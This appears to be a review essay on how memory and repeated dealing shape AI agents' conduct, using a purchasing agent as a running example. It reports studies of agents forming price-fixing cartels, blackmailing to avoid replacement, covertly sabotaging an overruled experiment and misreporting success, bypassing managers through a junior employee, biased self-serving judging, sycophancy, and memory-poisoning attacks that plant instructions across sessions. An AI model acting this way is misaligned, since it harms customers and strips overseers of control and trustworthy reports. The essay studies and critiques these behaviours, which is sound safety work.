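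How an agent program uses its model also matters. Kang (2026, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*) gave one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, the same rules and history but three ways of deciding. In separate conditions, the model answered directly, predicted its partner's next move and responded to that, or inferred the partner's overall strategy and simulated how the rest of the game might go. Kang predicted from theory that looking one move ahead would generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds, and that simulating the rest of the game would succeed. The experiments confirmed both predictions.

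The weights stayed the same, so neither trained niceness nor imitation can easily explain the difference. An operator can therefore make an agent more far-sighted without retraining its model. Kang also cites studies in which cooperation could emerge but was easily disrupted by the choice of opponent or by seemingly minor changes in the prompt. These include earlier work on repeated games by Elif Akata and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

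### When cooperation harms customers

Suppose two suppliers use AI agents to set the prices they quote to the purchasing firm. If the agents expect to compete every week, each can keep its price high as long as the other does, and threaten to undercut the other if it lowers its price. The prospect of future business sustains this agreement just as it sustains honesty, but the firm pays higher prices as a result.

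Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, has observed such agreements in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the newer model still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors, and was also worse at running its business.

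The improvement did not last. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

A cartel is a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because each member gains by secretly charging less. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The agents colluded even though they emailed under pseudonyms. A pseudonym that lasts all year still lets one seller recognise and punish another.

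In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about older models, agents in simulated auctions also fixed prices. They agreed on price floors and took turns at profitable trades, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. The post scored each game for how illegal the conduct would be. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of games, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 36%.

Agents may not need to communicate to collude. Kang cites research in which simpler pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. Kang also cites work that found collusion or unusually high prices, including a 2024 study of language models by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. The results of this work depended on the wording of the prompt and on opportunities to communicate.

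These simulations show that current models can collude, but they are poor evidence of why models do so. *Andon Labs*, a digest of what Anthropic published about testing Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an Arena prompt saying that agents would be shut down if they made too little money. This threat gives an agent a future to lose, but it is also an instruction to put profit first. To isolate the effect of repeated contact, researchers would have to compare these agents with sellers who meet only once, or check whether cartels break down in the last week of the simulated year.

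A firm benefits when a supplier expects more business from it, but not when rival suppliers expect to keep facing each other. A public record of each seller's prices can help customers find a good offer, but it can also help a cartel catch a member that undercuts the rest.

### Whether the incentive reaches beyond the task

In most of these experiments, the later rounds are part of the same task. The software shows the model the recent history, and the model is typically prompted to maximise its total points. The purchasing agent's situation is different because the session in which it takes a kickback ends long before the firm finds out. A model that gives up points in round 3 to earn more in round 20 might still ignore what happens to a later session.

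It is unclear how training on rewards affects whether a model cares about future rewards. If a developer scores each task separately, a model never benefits in training from doing worse on one task so that another goes better, so it might learn to care only about the current task. Alternatively, it might learn to value reward from any source and respond to a credible promise of reward next month. The firm could then use future rewards to influence the model, but so could a supplier that wanted the model to overlook its prices.

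Liu and colleagues offer a little evidence that post-training need not make a model short-sighted within a task. In their game about a shared resource, the promise of further rounds increased restraint by 6 percentage points before post-training, 14 after training on example answers, and 25 after further training on preferences or rewards. The effect did not grow steadily from stage to stage in the other games, and none of them tested rewards that arrive after the task is over.

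A direct test would let a model choose between points now and a larger gain for a later session under the same name, without telling it which to prefer. Researchers could then vary whether the later session used the same model, the same notes or only the same account. If the model gave up points only when its prompt told it to value the later session, the incentive would last only as long as the operator kept that instruction in the prompt. For now, a firm has better reason to rely on the operator's concern for future income than on the model's.

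## Experiments: what happens as memory builds up in ordinary use

An agent's memory can make its conduct worse even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose the purchasing agent again pays Supplier A 100 when a rival charges 90. It may be relying on an old note that says the rival has closed. This would be an error, because the agent is still trying to buy well and correcting the note would solve the problem. If it has instead bought from Supplier A so often that it no longer compares prices, although its instructions tell it to, this would be drift, a departure from its instructions or standards that serves no other aim. If it is trying to keep Supplier A in business, it is pursuing a goal of its own, and better records would do little to stop it. It might hide the cheaper quote, or look for another way to help Supplier A if the firm blocked the order.

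### Why a rising count of failures can mislead

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose memory fills up through ordinary work, with no attacker involved. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment. Months later Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication. The software retrieves Patient A's notes because they look relevant, and the assistant includes details from them in its reply.

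Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried to measure this risk by counting an agent's failures as it worked through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's failures mounted up, but so did those of an agent with no memory. A running total can't fall, and the emails were also becoming more frequent and more sensitive as the company's troubles grew. The count therefore couldn't separate the effect of a fuller memory from the effect of harder emails.

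To separate them, the researchers kept the test messages fixed. They ran an agent through the first 200 messages, froze its memory, and gave it 40 test messages without saving anything from the test. Then they reset the agent, replayed the first 400 messages, and gave it the same 40 test messages, and so on. Harder test messages therefore can't explain any increase in failures from one snapshot to the next.

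The model might have failed on some of these messages anyway, so it also answered each one without memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attributed a failure to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the software had retrieved. Unsafe replies included leaks of private information, promises the agent had no authority to make, and contradictions of established facts. Another AI model judged the replies. This method doesn't count the failures that memory prevents.

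### How much worse the agents became

Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the invented streams, designs that searched widely and kept material for a long time reached failure rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. The failure rate of a short-term memory, which keeps only the latest messages, stayed roughly flat, often at 0.1 to 0.2. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, but the designs ranked in the same order.

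The researchers picked harmless-looking messages on which at least one memory design had already failed in a trial run, so these figures do not mean that an office assistant would mishandle a third of its email in practice. When they chose messages at random, the failure rate again rose with memory, but from a lower level. The selected messages are still useful for comparing designs and snapshots.

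The judge also overcounted the failures caused by memory. A person checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 failures that the judge had blamed on memory. If half of such failures were false throughout, a reported rate of 0.4 would really be about 0.2. Memory still did harm overall, since the person rated 177 of the 855 replies written with memory as unsafe, compared with 83 of the 855 written without it.

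Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that false alarms can't explain the upward trend, because the judge's mistakes don't depend on how much memory has built up. But in their own figures, the judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe replies written with memory and 5% of those written without it, so it might also make more mistakes as memory grows.

The messages' content mattered more than their order. When the researchers shuffled the messages, several designs still got worse as memory grew, although one that arranges its memories in a tree improved a lot. Wide searches are risky because they are more likely to return something from the wrong context. Summaries can also cause errors. In one case, two employees were due severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, the memory stored these as a range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000. But one of the designs that got much worse returned only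 original text, so performance can decline even without summaries.

Most of these failures are errors. In another case, an agent used an old postcode from memory even though the current email thread contained the correction. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for acting on an out-of-date version of a fact when the current one is in the context window. Despite the name, this report counts it as an error. Better search would not fix it, because the agent already has the right information.

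A second experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues used OpenClaw and a similar program, SecLaw. The agent had earlier written itself a note on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service was running, and following the note could expose passwords. The researchers used unique passwords so that software could search for them in the agent's replies, files and logs, without the need for a judge. They then added to the agent's memory up to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless, unrelated exchanges with developers.

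In all seven combinations of model and program, agents exposed passwords more often as this unrelated material grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest and Claude Opus 4.6 slowest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at two of the 20 jobs tested (a rate of 0.10) on OpenClaw but reached six (0.30) on SecLaw. No agent flagged the problem, so a firm can't count on its agent to report this kind of failure.

This result is closer to drift, because the agents had the same risky note each time but took less care with it. A long memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, or a long history of routine work on configuration files may make passwords seem like ordinary text. Filling the memory with unrelated material, such as travel plans, would help show which explanation is right.

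### Checking what the agent has retrieved

If a failure depends on a retrieved item, software can look for that item before the agent responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a detector that compares the people and details in a new message with those in the retrieved notes. It also uses the notes' age and how closely they match the message. If the detector raises an alarm, the software could remove the suspect notes, have the agent answer without memory, or send the case for checking.

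The detector's recall, the share of failures it caught, was 97.0% on the medical stream and 98.4% on the registrar stream. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was much lower. The score combining recall and precision was 0.692 for the medical stream and 0.573 for the registrar stream, which implies a precision of roughly 54% and 40%. Even these figures are probably too high, because they treat the judge's verdicts as correct. On the registrar stream, the person who checked the judge confirmed only 29% of the failures it had attributed to memory.

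Precision also falls when failures are rare. If 30% of the medical test cases were failures, the detector must have flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. In an office where only 2% of messages would go wrong, it would flag more than a third of all messages, and only about one in 19 of those flags would be correct. That is too many messages for people to check by hand. The false alarms might be acceptable if the agent answered flagged messages without its memory, although the firm would lose much of the memory's benefit.

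The detector would probably help less with the password failures. In those cases, the agent was following its own note about the current task, so comparing people and details would reveal no mismatch.

### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Firms often want an agent to save what worked so that it can repeat it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's attempts to improve itself have harmful results. In one experiment, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

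Ten queries are too few to estimate a rate. For a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the memories recorded that a shortcut had earned good ratings, but taking it now would harm the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across seven leading models, agents took the harmful shortcut in about 72% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Because the memories were handwritten, the test shows that models will follow such memories but does not measure how often ordinary work produces them.

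Memories can also make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. With those strategies, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The same instruction cut the rate of harmful shortcuts in the 40 cases from 72% to 51%.

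Any long addition to the prompt might weaken a model's caution, whatever it says. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. Their agents did harmless tasks on websites and saved what they learned. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks to do in a web browser, either with the saved lessons or with extra instructions of the same length. The agents carried out these shares of the harmful tasks:

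| Model | No saved lessons | Saved lessons | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

So the content of the lessons caused most of the shift to unsafe conduct. Zhao and colleagues read cases where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe conduct, and found that most of the lessons responsible explained how to carry out a task but not when to stop. Some lessons merely helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it finish tasks that had previously failed for technical reasons. Such cases accounted for 39% of Claude's switches in a simulated household. In those cases the agent had become more capable, but not necessarily more willing to do harm.

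Instructions written by experts have a similar effect. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models harmless step-by-step procedures, some written by experts and some drawn from agents' past successes. The main tests used the procedures drawn from past successes. These raised the agents' success rate on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which they did something unsafe by the same amount. The expert procedures raised that share by 12.7 points.

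Unlike the main measure used by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, this comparison also includes cases where saved material helped. With one model, Qwen3-30B, 50 of 151 safe runs became unsafe and 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. Agents acted unsafely more often when the procedures were relevant. The rate was 53% of harmful requests with procedures that matched the request, 43% with procedures picked at random, and 39% with unrelated text of the same length. Success and unsafe conduct both increased further when agents refined their procedures using feedback from harmless tasks alone.

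Zhao and colleagues found that saving examples of refusals limited the harm but also made agents refuse harmless tasks. For example, a purchasing agent whose notes record 300 completed orders, and never stopping to ask, might be too ready to pay a suspicious invoice. If the firm adds many examples of blocked payments, the agent might hold up genuine orders. Zhang and colleagues had better results with software that checks each action just before the agent carries it out. The software reduced unsafe conduct by 24 to 46 points, and the agents still did better on harmless tasks than agents with no procedures.

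Except where an agent only became more capable, these experiments mostly show drift in an agent's standards. The customer service agent comes closest to having a new goal, because it seems to be trying to get high ratings, but it may have been repeating what had worked. Researchers could test this by making refunds stop earning high ratings and seeing whether the agent looks for another way to get high ratings.

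### Keeping to instructions over a long run

Other researchers have tested whether agents drift from a goal they were given at the start. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a model managed investments for an imaginary firm, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news and emails containing arguments for the other aim, but no order to change. Arike and colleagues scored goal drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

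When the goal was stated briefly, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions said that this was the agent's only goal. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

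To test whether the agents had forgotten an instruction now far back in the context window, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one token repeated to fill the same space, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with meaningless text, agents drifted more as the number of replaced actions grew. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their own past actions, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

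*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the 30-step test with newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its full history in their context windows, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder goal-switching test. Many of the others recognised the right goal and bought the right shares, but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

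Some of this was error. GPT-5-mini did much better when its instructions stated that the money it had to invest included the shares it already held. The setting also mattered, as most models recovered well from a bad history in a simulated emergency department.

Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's goal by editing its original instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Claude switched to the new goal when it was allowed to reason at length first, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. A firm that rewrites its purchasing agent's instructions should check that the agent's behavior changes too, especially if the agent's history contains many examples of the old policy.

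These tests kept the agent's whole history in one context window, whereas saved notes may give a new session fewer examples to copy. The results are therefore most informative about long sessions and systems that pass a complete record to a successor.

Drift can also reflect values that a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to follow throughout. In one test, the agent was to save time by not rechecking users' logins, but comments in the code said this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It rarely broke the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Grok Code Fast 1, however, became less cautious in one respect, as it stopped protecting users' privacy in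 response to comments in the code.

An AI judge found that GPT-5 mini had planned these violations. Without the comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also increasingly broke a rule to put test passwords in the code, but the judge found no planning in those cases, and they were probably errors. In its planned violations, GPT-5 mini repeatedly chose security over its instructions, which is closer to pursuing a goal than the drift in the investment tests is. But each task offered only two options, and Saebo and colleagues did not test whether the agent would work towards security across tasks or try to stop anyone from correcting it.

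### Continuing misconduct that is already under way

In a continuation test, researchers give a model a history in which an agent has already begun to misbehave, then check what the model does next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used these tests to study sabotage. In the settings described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the model is a research assistant inside an AI company, with the job of improving, changing or monitoring an AI model. That model is the assistant itself in some scenarios and a different model in others. Comparing the two shows whether the assistant acts differently when its own replacement is at stake, which would be some evidence of a goal.

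The institute also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that the model did not start sabotaging research on its own. But when its history contained reasoning and actions already partway towards sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and did so covertly in most of these cases. Verma and Tkeshelashvili give no absolute rates, and an increase from 2% to 4% would be much less worrying than one from 30% to 60%.

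Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same model as its best-aligned yet "by essentially all available measures". The two findings are compatible, because a model can be less likely to start misbehaving but more likely to continue misconduct it finds in its history. The second tendency matters more for an agent with persistent memory than for one that starts each session afresh.

The covert sabotage is the strongest sign in these experiments that a model was pursuing a goal, because hiding the sabotage helps it succeed. But the researchers supplied the beginning of the plan, and the model may have been continuing the role set up by its history. The result therefore shows that a model can take up a harmful aim from its history, but it does not show that a model would form one in ordinary use. It also covers only part of Mallen's argument that goals can spread through memory, because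 no session had to write the aim into its notes or adopt it from notes alone.

A firm could run a small version of this test on its own purchasing agent. It could add an invented record of a concealed kickback to a copy of the agent's memory, start a new session, and see whether the agent continues the arrangement, ignores it or reports it.

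## Experiments: what agents do with knowledge of the people who supervise them

Suppose one reviewer checks the purchasing agent's orders for a year. The agent's notes could record which orders the reviewer questions, how long a report the reviewer will read and, if the agent handles company email, some of the reviewer's private affairs. The agent might use this knowledge to serve the reviewer better, to say what the reviewer wants to hear, or to put pressure on anyone who tries to replace it.

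The main reason to give an agent memory is to serve people better. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), people grew more satisfied over three sessions with agents that remembered their preferences. Memory becomes a problem when an agent adapts its factual claims or judgements to suit a person, as well as its manner.

### Agreeing with a user it remembers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether memory increases sycophancy. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which each student sent an average of 90 messages. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts in which, according to a Reddit forum, the person asking had behaved badly. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that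 this person was in the wrong.

Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations:

| Model | Sycophantic with no background | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
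| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. Llama and Gemini also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student, so some of the effect comes from having a long history, whatever it contains.

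Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a similar gap between full histories and extracted memories. They invented conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a question to which that belief implied the wrong answer. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without the history switched to the user's view. On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched 6% of the time with the full conversation in its context window, and 18% to 41% with notes from three commercial memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from under 2% to 40% with one of these systems. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2's rate rose only from about 1% to 3–4%.

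Bensal and colleagues mostly blame the software that writes the memories, which tends to save the user's claims and drop the assistant's objections. When the simulated user accepted a correction, the rate for one system fell from 42% to 7%. When the user's belief was right, the saved notes corrected 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions. So the models relied on a one-sided record whether or not it was true, and there is no sign that they were trying to win the user's favour.

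This is an error rather than a goal, and storing both sides of the conversation should prevent much of it. Until then, if the reviewer once mistakenly said that Supplier A was always cheapest, the purchasing agent might keep confirming it.

### Leaving out what a reader seems not to want

A report can also mislead a reviewer without containing anything false. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety, each with two or three facts that a good answer had to include. Five models answered the questions with and without a saved note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". The note made every model more likely to leave out at least one required fact. The share of answers missing a required fact rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete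 answers did not indicate that anything was missing.

Short answers can be complete. When asked where to put a generator, the same Gemini model fit the safety warning into 23 words.

Models also drew broad conclusions from passing remarks. In one test, a user arranging something unrelated, such as a dinner menu, mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait. Four of the five models then left out critical facts on other topics 5 to 14 percentage points more often than they did with neutral memory. Having any earlier chat accounted for part of this increase.

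Telling the models not to omit anything important mainly made them disclose their omissions. With the strongest set of cues, this instruction cut the share of Gemini's answers with undisclosed omissions from 54% to 5%, but 58% of its answers were still incomplete. Having the model list the essential facts before it saw the user's profile worked better for four of the five models. A firm could do the same with its purchasing agent, so that a reviewer who once asked for brief reports is still told that a supplier wants three months' payment in advance.

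### Changing a report to suit the reviewer

An auditor should change an estimate because of new evidence, not merely because a superior dislikes it. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models meet this standard. The study used eight models at different levels of reasoning, making 12 set-ups in all. In each, the model played a senior associate at an audit firm. In one task, it estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills. The manufacturer had set aside $850,000, about $1.1 million less than the audit team expected. Someone then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason.

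An objection from the partner in charge shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 set-ups. An objection from a colleague of equal rank, or from a reviewer at another firm, did so in seven. The partner's objection moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimate by about 24% of the disputed gap (roughly $265,000 in the example) and Claude Opus 5.5's by about 5%. The manufacturer's own finance chief had much less influence. The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never gave way when the finance chief pushed for a lower figure.

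The GPT-6 models and Opus revised their estimates almost exclusively towards the more cautious figure, so their deference would seldom help someone trying to hide a loss. Sonnet and several other models revised in both directions. Models usually justified the new figure from the original documents and mentioned the superior's objection in only a minority of cases, so someone reading the file later would have trouble telling that the objection had changed the number.

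Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion and the finance chief hint at a job. The models then revised their estimates less and described the hints as threats to their independence. This is reassuring about crude bribes but reveals little about real incentives, because a model has no career to advance. Wang also told the models what the reviewer thought, whereas an agent with memory would have to infer this from months of comments.

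*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that how truthfully models reported the reasons for their answers depended on which checking rule they were told to expect.

The reviewer may itself be an AI model, and its reports can depend on what people will do with them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its instructions. The AI under review had always refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct answer was "no". When the prompt said that answering "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered incorrectly 86% of the time, compared with 17% when the prompt said that "yes" would have that effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74% and 3%.

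Lynch and colleagues chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, so these rates would not apply to a dispute over an invoice. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, mostly because it then declined to answer. But the result still adds to the earlier worry about a reviewer built on the same model as the agent. The two may share values as well as blind spots, so the reviewer could protect the agent without getting anything in return.

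### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic published the best-known tests of whether models use private information as leverage. A model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, with an objective and access to email. It learned from the emails that it might be taken offline and replaced, and that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair. It could then threaten to reveal the affair.

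Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The threat of replacement seems to have given the models a reason to misbehave in these runs, whereas in the theory of repeated dealing it keeps an agent honest.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that the scenario was contrived. They point out that, according to the experiment's supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of achieving the objective and put strong pressure on the model. The test therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but is weak evidence of how often they would do so in a less artificial situation. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model can play a blackmailer as an actor plays a gangster, without any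 lasting wish to blackmail people. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) also criticises scheming experiments for resembling real conditions too little.

Later work at Anthropic partly supports the comparison with acting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

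The criticism is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast for an ordinary office. It is less reassuring about real conflicts, because an agent that is playing a part can still send a real threatening email. The tests also do not show whether the models wanted to survive. They may only have been trying to complete their assigned objective, which they could not do once offline.

### How newer models behave

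Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in all runs of the original test. But Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

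A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the 2025 rates, so recognition explains only part of the improvement.

Lynch and colleagues then looked for new kinds of misconduct in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment because it might affect another AI's welfare. The model read its old messages and found that the project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post. In this role, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that open resistance would fail. It secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and confessed only when the lead asked pointed questions.

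Gemini sabotaged the experiment covertly in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in eight more. Of 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. Many of the others delayed or altered the work without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. Gemini remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model, so it may behave differently in real work.

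In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 had found apparent evidence that its company was misreporting a safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the software blocked its attempt to email outside auditors. It turned to a junior employee, whom it described in its private reasoning as "scared but possibly willing to act". It gave her evidence, reminded her what was at stake and helped her write a post for a channel shared with researchers at other companies. It also warned her of the risks and told her she didn't have to do anything. This was milder than blackmail, and for a better cause, but the model used what it knew about a person's feelings to bypass its supervisors' decision. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to measure how often models did this.

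Researchers designed the scenarios to find failures and often adjusted them to particular models, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved in testing could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%. The results suggest that blackmail has become rare on the original test, but that some newer models still act against their supervisors in other ways.

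### Whether agents would gather leverage over months

In most of these tests, the agent gets its knowledge in one session, so the results show what a model does with leverage but not whether it would gather leverage over months. According to its instructions, Gemini had worked on the research project for two months, but it had only a written history of that time. In the blackmail test, the damaging email was already there for the model to read.

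Models can search for leverage over people when asked. In one run described by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. An agent that collected such information for its own use would have to notice that a fact might be useful later, save it before needing it, and retrieve it when a conflict arose.

A direct test could run the purchasing agent through 120 sessions of simulated work, with only its own notes carried from one session to the next. A few damaging facts about the reviewer would appear in passing in separate emails, along with equally memorable facts that were useless as leverage. In half the runs, the agent would learn early that the reviewer might replace it.

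Researchers would read the notes before any conflict began. If agents that expected to be replaced saved more of the damaging facts, but no more of the useless ones, that would be evidence that they were gathering leverage. If all agents saved both kinds equally, they would just be keeping too much. The reviewer would then announce the replacement, and the agent would have an ordinary way to object. For comparison, other agents would face the same decision with either no memory or the whole history supplied at once.

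The same simulation could show whether an agent exploits a reviewer's habits. One reviewer might never open orders below 500, while another might never question established suppliers. Researchers would swap the two reviewers halfway through and afterwards check every order, including those the reviewers skipped. If careless or dishonest buying moved to the orders the new reviewer ignored, the agent would have adapted to the person. If it stayed where it was, the agent would probably just be worse at that type of order.

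Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, show why agents with memory should be compared with agents without it that have worked for just as long. They had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Several changes in people's attitudes came mainly from repeated contact, whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them. The study measured effects on users rather than leverage. But if a simulation compared only the first month with the sixth, researchers could attribute to memory an effect that time alone had caused.

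The test would also need many runs to detect rare misconduct. If none of 100 simulated agents gathered leverage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

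## Experiments: memories planted by outsiders

An outsider can also get an agent to save false or hostile content that affects its later sessions, which is called memory poisoning. Suppose Supplier C sends the purchasing agent a quote, and the file contains a passage aimed at the agent instead of at people. The agent reads the file and saves a note that the firm has approved Supplier C for advance payment. A month later, in another session, the agent finds the note and pays Supplier C for three months of undelivered goods.

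### Three stages, spread over several sessions

A memory poisoning attack succeeds only if the agent saves the planted note, a later search returns it, and the agent acts on it. The attacker takes part only in the first step, by putting content where the agent will read it, and does not need to know what else is in the memory or when the firm will place its next order.

Early attacks required more access. According to Lin and colleagues, AgentPoison, published in 2024, succeeded more than 80% of the time after altering less than 0.1% of the stored records. But the attacker had to write to the store directly. By 2025 an attacker could plant records just by asking the agent questions, and by 2026 an attacker could plant them through a web page that the agent happened to visit.

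Planted memories are a variant of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read. An ordinary injection stops working when the session ends, so safeguards tend to inspect one session at a time. The agent makes no payment in the session when it reads Supplier C's quote, so a check on payments finds nothing wrong. By the time it pays in a later session, the quote is no longer in the context window, and the planted note looks like one of the agent's own. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering each session's prompts is not enough to protect agents that update their own memories.

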